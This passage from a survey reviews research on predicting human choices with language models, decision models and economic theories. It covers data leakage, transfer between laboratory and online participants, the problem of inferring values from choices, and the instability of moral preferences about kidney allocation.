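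A smaller model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, did significantly worse with reinforcement learning than with fine-tuning, and it failed to calculate expected values in its reasoning. When fine-tuned without reasoning, it predicted people's choices about as well as Qwen did. This fits the researchers' view that reinforcement learning brings out theories a model already learned in pretraining. They doubt that a model trained on text from before prospect theory would have discovered the theory this way. The method is therefore least likely to help with decisions that nobody has yet explained in writing. Even when a model's reasoning improves its predictions, it may be wrong about why people chose as they did, since different reasons can lead to the same prediction.

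### Stand-ins for survey and game participants

Some researchers have language models answer surveys or play games in place of human participants, but these models tend to understate how much people disagree. In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested whether decision models, a newer kind of system, do better. A decision model reads a description and a fixed list of options, then returns a probability for each option without writing any text. They compared ten decision models with eight language models, and singled out the four decision models that scored highest on a general benchmark. They did not fine-tune any of the models on the human answers.

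The first comparison used a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey about what households would do with 10% more or 10% less income. Each prompt described a real respondent's age, income, education and other characteristics. All four leading decision models matched the spread of human answers more closely than any of the eight language models did. Six of the language models did worse than a guess that all seven possible answers were equally common, because they gave a few answers too often. The two kinds of model were about equally good at giving the most typical answers.

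The second comparison used five economic games, including one about risk. In that game, a player opens as many of 100 boxes as she likes and earns money for each, but loses everything if one of the boxes she opens contains a bomb. Opening 50 boxes gives the highest expected payoff, equal to the value of 25 boxes. Opening 40 lowers the expected payoff to 24 boxes but raises the chance of winning something from 50% to 60%, so a risk-averse player might prefer it.

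Across all the games, the leading decision models again came closer than language models to the spread of human answers, but language models were better at giving typical answers. The decision models' advantage also looks less impressive because the best of them was closer to people than a uniform guess by only 2.4% of the range of possible answers, and one, Jev, was further away. On this measure, a model that spreads its probability because it cannot distinguish the options will score as more human than one that always gives the most common answer.

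The third comparison is more persuasive because it involved real job applicants, who chose between a standard office job and one with different working arrangements. As the pay gap between the jobs grew, the share of applicants who chose the better-paid one rose gradually. The leading decision models reproduced this pattern, while language models switched abruptly from one job to the other. Saxena and colleagues had first corrected the applicants' choices for inattention, because an estimated 25% to 30% of applicants had chosen at random. The models showed almost no inattention, so they would match the raw choices less well. The corrected figures may be better for learning what applicants value, but an employer forecasting how many will accept needs the raw ones.

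### Language models' own attitudes to risk

Anyone who uses a language model to make decisions or give advice needs to know what attitude to risk its answers imply. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) measured this by asking nine models what sure sum was equal in value to various gambles, then fitting prospect theory to the answers. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo answered consistently enough to analyze. Both were less risk averse than people about gains and treated the probabilities of gains almost exactly as stated. For losses, GPT-4 Turbo was risk seeking, as people tend to be, while GPT-4 was risk averse.

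Newer models have replaced both, so the specific results are now mostly of historical interest, but the study's findings about wording may last longer. Telling GPT-4 to be risk averse hardly changed its choices, and telling it not to be risk averse made it more risk averse with losses. Showing it one worked example changed its behavior, but showing it two, one with a gain and one with a loss, weakened or removed the effect. GPT-4 also became less loss averse when it played a teenager or a senior citizen. When it gave advice, it recommended less loss aversion to senior citizens than to teenagers or middle-aged people. Testing only the model's own gambling choices would not have revealed what it advises others to do.

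More recent evidence on wording is less discouraging, but it concerns different questions. Saxena and colleagues reworded one question in the spending survey, told the language models to act like a human, and removed the instruction that they were helpful assistants. After each change, the leading decision models still came closer to the spread of human answers than the language models did. But this conclusion compares kinds of model, so it can hold even if an individual model's answers shift. Language models also differed greatly from one another, and two of the eight fitted the survey answers far better than the rest. A measurement of one model's risk attitude therefore needs repeating for each new model, in the wording and role in which people will use it.

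### Test problems in the training text

Companies train language models on internet text, which includes published experiments, often with every problem and answer. A model's training data may therefore include the problems used to test it. If the data also include the result, such as 71% of participants picking option B, a correct prediction may show only that the model memorized it. Even without the exact problem, the model can benefit from articles and textbooks that describe the usual findings of well-known experiments.

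Holding back part of a data set from fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that it was absent from the pretraining text. Zhu, Xie and colleagues reserved a tenth of choices13k for testing, but they had no control over the text used to pretrain Qwen. The same applies to the experiments that Binz and colleagues left out of Psych-101. Comparing Centaur with Llama helps, because both have the same pretraining and leaked test data could raise both scores. But it doesn't fully solve the problem, since fine-tuning might also make a model better at using memorized data.

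A leak doesn't guarantee a good score. Llama 3's choices explained only 14.2% of the variance in choices13k, so it was not reproducing the published proportions when the researchers asked it to choose. Saxena and colleagues consider leaks likely in their comparisons, but they cite Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), who found that language models could still accurately predict the results of studies published after the models were trained. This is evidence that the models can do more than reproduce results from their training data, at least when predicting the average effect of a treatment.

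Arithmetic-GPT avoids the problem because its makers know every equation in its training data. For a large commercial model, the surest test uses unpublished human decisions. A hospital that uses a language model because it has few recorded decisions would still need to set some of them aside, unpublished, to test whether the model can predict them.

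## Whether a model trained on one group or set of problems works on another

A hospital with no recorded decisions of its own might use a model trained on another hospital's decisions. Its patients may differ from those in the training data, which might, for example, include nobody over 70. Its physicians may also weigh the same facts differently and so make a different choice between the same two patients.

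Statisticians call a change in the problems covariate shift. A change in how people answer the same problems has several names, including model shift. It can happen because the people are different, or because the same people face different conditions, such as higher stakes or less time. Most new settings involve both kinds of change. If only the problems change, the training data still accurately reflect how people decide, but the model has to extend that pattern to new cases. If people answer the same problems differently, even a perfect model of the old group will be wrong about the new one. For example, if 95% of students pick the better of two gambles but only 76% of online workers do, a model that predicts the students perfectly will have a squared error of (0.95 − 0.76)² = 0.036 for the workers.

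### Laboratory students and online workers

Choices between gambles again provide the best measurements. The choices13k data set was designed to match the format of the choice prediction competitions as closely as possible, so a model trained on one data set might predict the other. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*. The 2015 competition's participants were students at two Israeli universities, who earned about 45 shekels on average. The choices13k participants were American workers on Mechanical Turk, who earned much less.

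Thomas and colleagues rebuilt several models from earlier studies, trained them on one data set and tested them on both. They also used the 2018 competition's problems, except those in a newer format. The table gives mean squared errors on test problems, multiplied by 100. "Pretrained" means the network first learned to imitate BEAST, the psychological model from the competitions.

| Model | Training choices | 2015 laboratory | 2018 laboratory | choices13k |
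|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 2015 laboratory | 0.98 | 0.76 | 2.53 |
| Random forest | 2015 laboratory | 1.10 | 1.62 | 1.76 |
| Pretrained network | 2015 laboratory | 0.53 | 0.64 | 2.77 |
| Random forest | choices13k | 1.44 | 1.70 | 1.03 |
| Pretrained network | choices13k | 1.38 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| Network without pretraining | choices13k | 1.94 | 2.38 | 1.30 |

The laboratory-trained network was typically off by about 7 percentage points on the 2015 test problems and 17 on choices13k. Random variation in the answers explains only part of the 17-point error, because the pretrained network that learned from choices13k had an error of 1.00 on the same problems. Results on the 2015 test set were also a poor guide to which model to use online. Of all the models trained on laboratory choices, the network had the lowest error on the 2015 test set and the highest on choices13k.

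Training on far more data did not solve the problem. The pretrained network that learned from choices13k had an error of 1.38 on the 2015 test problems, more than twice that of the network trained on the competition's 90 problems. Pretraining reduced the error on these laboratory problems from 1.94 to 1.38, although Bourgin and colleagues had found that it gave almost no benefit on other choices13k problems when they used the full choices13k training set. Some of the improvement may be due to laboratory data, since BEAST's parameters came from the 2015 training problems.

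On the 2018 test set, which contained new problems and new students from the same two universities, the laboratory-trained network's error rose only from 0.53 to 0.64. This small increase suggests that most of its difficulty with choices13k came from the different people or conditions, rather than from new problems of a familiar kind. The evidence is indirect, because the data sets share too few problems to directly compare students' and workers' answers to the same gambles. Choices13k may also contain kinds of gamble that the 90 laboratory problems didn't cover.

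### What decision noise explains

To find out how the two groups differed, Thomas and colleagues gave the gambles in choices13k to two networks, one trained on laboratory choices and one on online choices, and compared their predictions. The predictions differed most when one gamble was much better than the other, and in those cases the online-trained network predicted choice proportions closer to 50%. The basic numbers describing each gamble explained only 12% of the variance in the difference between the networks. Adding simple comparisons, such as the gap in expected value, and features from earlier psychological research raised this to 58%.

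The human choices show the same pattern. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amount. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, gamble A pays $96 with a 90% chance, $14 with a 5% chance and $12 with a 5% chance. Gamble B pays $96 with an 85% chance, $90 with a 5% chance and $12 with a 10% chance. A dominates because it gives a better chance of winning $96 and of avoiding the $12, and the same 90% chance of winning at least $90, although the $90 prize makes B look attractive. In almost all such problems in the 2015 data, people chose the dominating gamble 84% to 100% of the time, compared with 62% to 97% in choices13k.

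Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online workers' decisions were noisier. They tested this by adjusting the laboratory-trained network's predictions in two steps:

1. Convert the predicted proportion into odds and raise the odds to the power 0.62, which moves every prediction toward 50%.
2. Assume that 27.6% of participants guess, so that half of them pick each gamble, and that the rest choose according to the adjusted prediction.

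If the network predicts that 95% of people will pick a gamble, the odds are 19 to 1. The first step reduces them to about 6.3 to 1, or 86%. The second step gives 0.724 × 86% + 0.276 × 50%, or about 76%. A prediction of 60% falls only to 55%, so the adjustment is largest when the network predicts that nearly everyone will make the same choice.

This adjustment reduced the network's error on choices13k from 2.77 to 1.53, removing 70% of the gap between it and the pretrained network trained on choices13k. On the 2015 laboratory problems, it raised the error from 0.53 to 1.43, as one would expect if students guess less. A very simple description therefore accounts for much of the difference between the students and the online workers. But Thomas and colleagues fitted its two numbers, 0.62 and 27.6%, to online choices, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the workers' behavior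 from the students' alone.

The adjustment leaves a gap of 0.53 unexplained, and it doesn't establish what the noise is. Carelessness, lower pay and less practice (online participants faced each problem ten times, compared with 25 in the laboratory) could all move choice proportions toward 50%. Real disagreement would look the same, because if half of a group firmly prefers one gamble and half the other, the proportion is 50%, as it would be if everyone guessed. Thomas and colleagues had only the proportions, and they note that measuring such differences between people would require data on individuals' decisions. Choices of dominated gambles are better evidence of mistakes, since hardly anyone has a reason to prefer one. The estimated share of guessers is also similar to Saxena and colleagues' estimate that 25% to 30% of job applicants chose at random.

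Laboratory choices aren't necessarily a better record of human judgment than online choices. Thomas and colleagues cite one study in which laboratory participants often failed to follow instructions, and another in which Mechanical Turk workers did better than laboratory participants on a similar check. Online choices would also be more useful to a shop predicting what its online customers will click on.

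The finding also limits how widely Peterson and colleagues' models apply. Their mixture of theories, trained on online workers' choices, would predict that the students pick dominated gambles more often than they do. Peterson and colleagues tested their models on a separate sample, but they recruited it through Prolific, another online platform, so the test could not have revealed a difference between online and laboratory participants.

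### Measuring transfer across 44 groups

Two data sets allow only two comparisons, from the laboratory to the internet and back. Andrews and colleagues assembled 44, from 14 papers in experimental economics. Each contains the answers of a different group of participants, who stated what sure sum they considered equal in value to various gambles with two possible payoffs. One paper alone contributed groups from 30 countries. Andrews and colleagues call each group a domain, and use three measures of how well a model fitted in one domain works in another:

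- **Transfer error** is the model's error in the new domain.
- **Normalized transfer error** is the transfer error divided by the lowest error that any of the models under comparison achieves when fitted to the new domain's own data.
- **Transfer deterioration** is the transfer error divided by the error of the same model when fitted to the new domain's own data.

Suppose a model fitted in one country typically misses people's valuations in another by $6. If refitted there, it would miss by $4, and the best of the models would miss by $3. The transfer error is $6, the normalized transfer error is 2 ($6 divided by $3), and the transfer deterioration is 1.5 ($6 divided by $4). An analyst choosing between models would look at transfer error or its normalized form, which adjusts for some groups being harder to predict than others. Transfer deterioration shows how much new data would improve the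 model she already has. A low value isn't always a good sign, because a model that predicts badly everywhere can do almost as badly after refitting.

Andrews and colleagues compared two economic theories, expected utility and prospect theory, with two flexible algorithms, a random forest and kernel regression. A random forest averages many decision trees, while kernel regression relies most on the training gambles that resemble the new one. When the researchers trained and tested the models within the same group, each algorithm beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. The margin was small. Prospect theory's typical error averaged 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's averaged 1.21 times.

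Next, they trained each model on each of the 44 groups and tested it on every other group, which gave 44 × 43 = 1,892 transfer errors per model. The 5th and 95th percentiles of these errors form a forecast interval, a range likely to contain the model's error on a group not yet studied.

Although the range covers 90% of the observed errors, the guarantee for a new group is weaker. With a 45th group there would be 45 × 44 = 1,980 possible pairs, and the researchers have seen 1,892 of them, or 43/45. In general, for n observed groups with one used for training, the chance that the interval contains the new error is at least

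2τ(n − 1)/(n + 1) − 1,

where τ is the upper percentile as a fraction. With τ = 0.95 and n = 44, this comes to 81%. The calculation makes no assumption about the shape of the errors, but it does assume that the new group is a random draw from the same source as the old ones.

For normalized transfer error, the interval runs from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. In favorable cases, both models do almost as well as the best model fitted to the new group, but in unfavorable cases the random forest can do far worse. On the same pairs, the random forest's error is sometimes much higher than prospect theory's but rarely much lower. The models differ even more in transfer deterioration, so data on the new group would improve the flexible algorithms much more than prospect theory.

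Andrews and colleagues found that the algorithms transferred worse with settings chosen for accuracy within the training group than with the software's default settings.

### Why the flexible models failed

Andrews and colleagues doubt that learning quirks of the training group is the main reason a flexible model might transfer badly, since prospect theory is also quite flexible. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* reports that prospect theory scores only 0.28 for restrictiveness on gambles with two payoffs, where 0 means that a model can fit any pattern.

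The paper that covers 30 countries provides a better test. Participants in 29 of the countries valued the same 27 gambles, and those in the other valued 23 of them. Andrews and colleagues repeated their analysis using only these 30 groups. The forecast intervals for transfer error became indistinguishable across the models, although small differences remained in the other two measures. Predicting choices in a new country reduced the algorithms' accuracy no more than the theories', provided that the gambles stayed the same.

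A simplified version of the researchers' example shows why. Suppose the training group values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. An expected utility model can fit this exactly with a suitably curved utility function, and a decision tree can fit it by predicting $3 for everything. If a new group values the same gamble at $4, both models are off by $1. Now suppose the new group values a different gamble, a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10, at $11. The tree still predicts $3, while the expected utility model predicts a little under $11 because its formula relates a gamble's value to its payoffs.

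Real random forests are less crude but have the same weakness. Each prediction is an average of answers in the training data, so a forest trained on gambles that people valued at $10 or less cannot predict $50. In three of the 44 groups, the researchers varied only the probabilities and kept the two prizes constant. A forest trained on one of these groups cannot learn that larger prizes are worth more, while prospect theory assumes it.

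Andrews and colleagues estimate that the random forest's error averages 5.47 times prospect theory's when one of these three groups supplies the training data, and 1.43 times otherwise. Those cases make up 129 of the 1,892 pairs, or 6.8%. The top of the forecast interval, 6.42, marks off the worst 5% of pairs, so it may largely reflect these unusually narrow experiments. The random forest still transferred worse than prospect theory from the other groups, but a developer whose training problems vary in every relevant respect faces a smaller risk than the interval suggests.

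Without looking at anyone's answers, Andrews and colleagues predicted the ratio of the two models' errors from facts about the training and test gambles, such as how much their prizes varied. Their predictions had 70% less error than always predicting the average ratio.

So a change in how people answer makes every model less accurate, while new problems mainly affect flexible models. Even a correct theory of how students weigh payoffs can't predict the choices of workers who guess. This fits the results of Thomas and colleagues, where BEAST, which is a theory, did almost as badly on choices13k as the laboratory-trained network.

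The advantage of theories may not extend far beyond gambles. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, whose author co-wrote the transfer study, mentions a similar result by Gechter and colleagues (2019) for programs that pay poor families who meet certain conditions. In new places, economic models produced better policy recommendations than flexible algorithms did. But the paper calls for more evidence on how broadly the result applies. Wu (2026), in *Computational Methods in Economics*, a dissertation that includes a later version of the transfer study, calls the evidence suggestive. Kidney allocation also has no equivalent of prospect theory to carry from one hospital to another. A flexible model trained on patients who differ only in age and waiting time has no basis for weighting the fact that a patient has three children.

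### When the new setting is unlike the old ones

A forecast interval assumes that the new group resembles the old ones, and it is unreliable if the group doesn't. Andrews and colleagues point out that this assumption fails if researchers choose where to run experiments for reasons connected to the results. All 44 groups took part in published experiments on two-payoff gambles, so the interval is of little use for judging how well the models would predict other decisions, such as which pension people choose.

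Analysts can weaken the assumption by setting a limit, Γ, on how different the new setting might be. Any given kind of group could then be up to Γ times more or less likely to appear in the new setting than in past research. The analyst widens the interval to allow for the worst case and replaces n + 1 in the formula with n + Γ². Even with the wider interval, the guarantee drops from 81% to 70% when Γ = 2 and to 54% when Γ = 3. The comparison between models is less sensitive to Γ, since at every value the worst-case upper bound for prospect theory was no higher than the one for the random forest.

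The analyst must also decide what counts as a new setting, or domain. If each of the 30 countries is a separate domain, the forecast is partly about further countries in the same kind of study. It is about new studies, which usually differ in both gambles and participants, if each paper is a domain. Andrews and colleagues tried both definitions, and the flexible algorithms transferred worse under each.

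### What a small sample from the new setting can do

A few answers from the new group are often enough to show that a model trained on another group won't work for it. In the earlier kidney example, a survey of 100 members of the public would very probably reveal the 20-point gap between the public and the medical students, but it could easily miss a five-point gap.

If the survey gives the new group problems from the original training data, any real difference in the answers must come from the people or the conditions. New problems test whether the model can extend what it learned. By including some of each, the developer could tell which kind of shift she faces. Thomas and colleagues could establish this only indirectly because their data sets had so few problems in common.

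A small sample can also correct a model, if the correction is simple. Thomas and colleagues estimated their two noise parameters from more than 11,000 sets of online choices, with standard errors of 0.0015 for the share of guessers and 0.0038 for the power. Standard errors usually grow with the square root of the reduction in data, so with about 120 sets they would be roughly ten times as large (0.015 and 0.038). The adjusted prediction of 76% in the earlier example would still be within two or three percentage points of the figure from the full data. A network trained on about 100 online problems without pretraining did much worse in Bourgin and colleagues' experiment, with an error of 0.039, compared with 0.0153 for the adjusted laboratory network.

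Andrews and colleagues describe a general form of this approach, in which the analyst keeps some of a model's parameters and re-estimates the others in the new domain. With prospect theory, for example, the analyst might keep the curve for money and refit only the weighting of probabilities. It is hard to know which parameters to keep. If the new group differs in a way that the refitted parameters can't capture, collecting more answers will make the estimates more precise but won't correct the predictions.

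Several small samples from different places can be more useful than one large one. When Andrews and colleagues trained the models on three groups instead of one, the random forest and kernel regression came closer to the economic theories. Extra participants in a single experiment answer the same gambles, so they don't add new kinds of gamble as extra groups do.

Repeating some questions would help with the ambiguity in the noise model. Someone who guesses between two gambles will give the same answer twice only half the time, while someone with an unusual but firm preference will usually repeat it. A developer could then tell a group of guessers from an evenly divided group, even when both produce the same choice proportion.

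## Why people's choices do not settle what they value

Asking someone the same question again can show whether she is guessing, but not why she prefers one option to another. The reason matters more for deciding on her behalf than for forecasting her choices.

### One refusal, three explanations

Suppose a woman turns down a bet on a fair coin that would win her $110 or lose her $100. The bet is worth $5 on average, and at least three explanations fit her refusal:

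- She is loss averse, and a dollar lost matters to her more than 1.1 times as much as a dollar won.
- She weighs gains and losses equally but thinks her chance of winning is only 44%, which makes the bet worth 0.44 × 110 − 0.56 × 100 = −$7.60.
- She has ordinary values and accurate beliefs but made a slip, such as reading the prize as $11.

A person might turn down a bet because she is loss averse, in which case an AI system acting for her should decline it too. But if she turned it down because she was wrong about the odds or the prize, the system should correct her or accept the bet on her behalf.

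The researcher could help distinguish these explanations by offering her a second choice, between a sure $45 and a 50% chance of $100. She can't lose money either way, so loss aversion has no effect, and she should take the gamble, which is worth $50 on average. But if she thinks her chance of winning is 44%, the gamble is worth only $44 to her, and she should take the sure $45. A slip on the first bet wouldn't affect this choice, but she probably wouldn't repeat it if the researcher offered the first bet again.

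The second choice settles the matter only if no other explanation is possible. If she takes the $45, she might instead have the square-root utility described in the opening section, which would make the gamble worth only a sure $25 to her. Letting her choose which side of the coin to bet on would show whether she believes the coin favors tails, but not whether she believes she is unlucky whichever side she picks. Each new choice rules out some explanations, so we might hope that enough choices would leave only one.

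### Why more choices are not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no number of choices would be enough to settle what a person values. They imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation (her policy) and wants to split this policy into a reward function and a planner. The reward function is how much she values each action in each situation. The planner is whatever turns those values into actions, including her biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her policy if together they produce exactly what she does.

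The paper's first result is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, meaning every pattern of behavior. The proof takes one line, because the planner, which maps a reward function to a policy, can ignore the reward function and output what the person does. A woman who refuses a bet might therefore value having money, being poor, or nothing.

When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. The table applies their main cases to the woman's choices.

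| Explanation | What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Money, with extra weight on losses | She usually picks what she values most, with some mistakes |
| Reversed | The exact opposite | She usually picks what she values least |
| Habit | Nothing | She follows fixed habits |
| Circular | Doing whatever she in fact does | She always picks what she values most |

The argument against relying on simplicity has three steps:

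1. Any compatible explanation is enough to reproduce her whole policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. This takes very little extra code, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The habit and circular explanations add only a few lines of code to the policy. They are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. The ordinary explanation also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes, and how bad they are. It is therefore probably more complex.

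The first two steps hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the third as a conjecture. They point out that errors are hard to describe exactly. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that participants disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing arguments.

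Much of the conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false. Reversing both the values and the way of choosing adds almost nothing to a program's length, so the reversed explanation is always about as simple as the ordinary one. This means we can't use simplicity even to tell whether the woman wants more money or less.

### Assumptions that people already share

Armstrong and Mindermann agree that nobody seriously believes the reversed explanation. They conclude that people must rely on shared assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable behavior. They call these normative assumptions and argue that people can't get them from observation alone.

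Models of gambling choices already contain assumptions about how values lead to choices. The logistic curve used with prospect theory assumes that people usually pick what they value more and otherwise err at random. This rules out the possibility that people usually pick what they value less, but a consistent error can still look like a value. A woman who always underestimates her chances of winning would look risk averse. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, who addressed this by building particular biases into their model of how people choose, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. They then inferred preferences and biases together. This method can find only the biases its designers included.

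The argument is more worrying when the necessary assumptions are more controversial. To call the choice of a dominated gamble a mistake, an analyst need only assume that the person prefers more money to less, which hardly anyone would dispute. The study of New York City's bail judges relied on a stronger assumption, that judges mainly want to prevent the outcomes the algorithm predicts. A proof that covers every conceivable mind is a weak reason to doubt that people prefer more money, but a better reason to state the assumption about judges openly and check how much the results depend on it.

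### Evidence other than choices

Another reply is that observers can look at how a person decides as well as what she decides. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one unlikely hand would beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet, and either of two opposite goals could explain her choice. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will.

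If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code and see whether it estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behavior. But the observer would still have to know that a variable labeled as Bob's behavior really represented his behavior, and a human brain has no such labels.

A simpler approach is to ask the woman who refused the coin bet what she thinks her chance of winning is. In practice, her answer would usually be enough to tell pessimism from loss aversion. This doesn't refute the formal argument, because her answer is also behavior, and the observer has to assume that she is honest and understands herself. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

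### When a forecast is all that matters

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument doesn't prevent prediction, because their observer can already predict everything the person will do. Every explanation in the table gives the same forecasts. A developer who wants to predict only choice proportions, like the teams in the choice prediction competitions, doesn't have to decide whether λ measures a value or an error.

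This reply is weaker when data are sparse. A real developer doesn't know the whole policy, and explanations that fit the recorded choices equally well can imply different predictions about new ones, as loss aversion and pessimism do about the sure $45. They also imply different predictions about what the woman would do if someone convinced her that the coin was fair. She would now accept the bet if pessimism explained her earlier refusal, but would still refuse if loss aversion did.

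The difference between what people choose and what they value matters most when a system is supposed to make better decisions than the person it learns from. The system has to treat some of her choices as mistakes, which gives it a reason to overrule her. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a machine serving an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from her.

### Answers that change from day to day

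All of these replies assume that the person has settled values to find. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by repeating six questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, including the six repeated pairs, which showed the patients and their features in a different order each time. The researchers intended three of the six to be easy and three to divide people. They analyzed only participants who answered at least half of the 600 questions, which left 19 of 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second.

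In one contested pair of patients from the second study, the first would gain 10 years of life from a transplant, had waited five years, supported one elderly dependent, was underweight and could work 20 hours a week afterward. The second would gain 20 years of life, had waited three years, had no dependents, was obese and could work 40 hours a week afterward. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time.

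Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a participant's answers that favored the patient she chose more often. In the second study, average stability was above 99% for the easy pairs and 86% to 88% for the contested ones. Individual scores on contested pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five of the 52 participants chose the same patient every time in all six pairs. In the first study, only one of the three pairs intended to divide people did so, and its stability was 90%.

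These scores are slightly inflated because the measure counts whichever answer was more common. Someone who flipped a coin would score about 59% over 20 presentations. Based on the published averages and spread, a participant in the second study would give the same answer to a contested pair on two randomly chosen occasions only about 80% of the time. A model that always gave each participant's usual answer would match about 86% of their answers. To do better, it would need to know what made them answer differently on some occasions.

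Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes, since participants took longer on the contested pairs when they departed from their usual choice. For the pair described above, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the changes well either, since one of the easy pairs differed in all five features, as the contested pairs did.

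Close calls are a better explanation for why people change their answers. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, then used the weights to score both patients. On contested pairs, participants answered more consistently when the two scores were further apart, with a rank correlation of 0.54. Some of this correlation may come from the method itself, because the weights were estimated partly from the same repeated answers.

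### Whether people change their rule

The researchers also tested whether participants used a different rule in each session by training a separate model on each session and comparing the models' predictions across all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. At first sight, this suggests that a person's choices in one session are only slightly more similar to their own choices in another session than to other people's.

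But the models of the same person each learned from one session, about a tenth of the data used for the models of different people. With so little data, they would disagree more even if the person never changed. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by training models on the answers of an imaginary participant who always followed the same rule. This participant's models from different sessions agreed on 88.6% of pairs, so limited data could explain more than half of the disagreement between a real person's models. The remaining nine percentage points of disagreement suggest that people change their rules, if those rules are as easy to learn as the imaginary participant's.

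Boerstler and colleagues think that 80% to 90% stability is good enough for many purposes, but not for deciding who gets a kidney. They recommend repeating difficult questions before basing policy on the answers. Their samples were small and concentrated in the United States, and the participants had nothing at stake, so doctors or patients might be either more or less consistent.

### When people would rather not choose

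Someone whose answer changes may have preferred not to give one. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues asked two groups of online participants about 15 pairs of kidney patients. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient from each pair. The 62 in the other could flip a coin instead, and did so in 275 of their 930 answers (30%).

Analysts often assume that people who choose to flip a coin between two patients have no preference. On that assumption, an analyst could discard the coin flips or split each one evenly between the two patients. The more popular patients received 89% of the votes with the first method and 77% with the second. In the group that had to choose, they received 83%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who wanted to flip a coin would have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced to choose.

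McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Participants overwhelmingly favor the lighter drinker when they have to choose, but most would rather flip a coin. They may notice the difference without thinking it a good enough reason to decide who gets the kidney. For one pair of patients that showed this pattern, 54 of the 60 participants who had to choose picked the same patient, but 35 of the 62 who could flip a coin did so. A record of only the forced choices would show near-unanimous agreement, even though more than half of the people who could decline to choose did.

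McElfresh and colleagues turned five possible reasons for indecision into models. A person flips a coin if:

- the patients seem almost equally deserving;
- one seems far more deserving than the other;
- neither seems deserving enough;
- both seem very deserving; or
- neither is better in every respect.

The first model gives each patient a utility, u, based on age, drinking and number of dependents. Choosing patient A scores u(A) − u(B), choosing B scores u(B) − u(A), and flipping a coin scores a fixed threshold, λ (not the λ of prospect theory). The probability of each answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the three scores. If u(A) is 1.2, u(B) is 0.9 and λ is 0.5, the scores are 0.3, −0.3 and 0.5, and the model predicts A 36% of the time, B 20% and a coin flip 44%. If u(A) rises to 2.2, the chance of a coin flip falls to 29%.

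In a second study, 132 participants each judged 40 random pairs, with the option of flipping a coin. The researchers excluded the 26 who never flipped, fitted the models to half of each remaining person's answers and tested them on the other half. The first model predicted best for 29 of the 106 people, and the model in which both patients seem very deserving predicted best for 22. A neural network was best for 30 people, but it overfitted and so did worse than random guessing for a typical participant.

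McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people are indecisive for different reasons. That is plausible, but 20 test answers per person are too few to establish any one person's reason. The two leading theories each gave a typical participant's answer a probability of about 43%, compared with 41% for a standard model and 33% for guessing. With differences this small, which model best predicts a person's answers will often depend on chance.

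### The same choice for different reasons

Interviews can show reasons that a record of choices leaves out. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews with 20 members of the American public in 2024. The interviewers asked each person to imagine serving on a hospital committee that sets rules for allocating kidneys, choose between the two patients in each of three pairs, and explain each choice. Two of the pairs came from Boerstler and colleagues' contested set, and split the interviewees 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

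Many interviewees agreed that a feature mattered but disagreed about why. Some counted past smoking or drinking against a patient because they expected her to take poor care of the new kidney, and others because they thought she was partly responsible for her illness. The first group was making a prediction, while the second was judging what people deserve. Both reasons lead to the same choice, as loss aversion and pessimism do in the coin bet, but they would lead to different choices if the committee learned that the patient had given up drinking for good.

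Interviewees also interpreted waiting time differently. Some took it as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of how long the patient had suffered, and some as a fair place in line. The interviewers had told everyone that patients survive five to ten years on dialysis on average, and some people counted waiting time only once it reached about five years.

Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or otherwise departed from a steady scale. Some considered whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many. A standard model gives each extra year or dependent the same weight, so it would wrongly predict that someone who treats one year of waiting the same as four cares about the difference. Some interviewees also ignored small differences, or used a feature they thought unfair only to break ties.

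Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty, some of whom said that more information about the patients might change their decision. Some of the instability that Boerstler and colleagues measured may therefore come from people working out what they think. If so, answers should become more consistent over the sessions, whereas random error would continue at the same rate. An average across all sessions can't distinguish the two.

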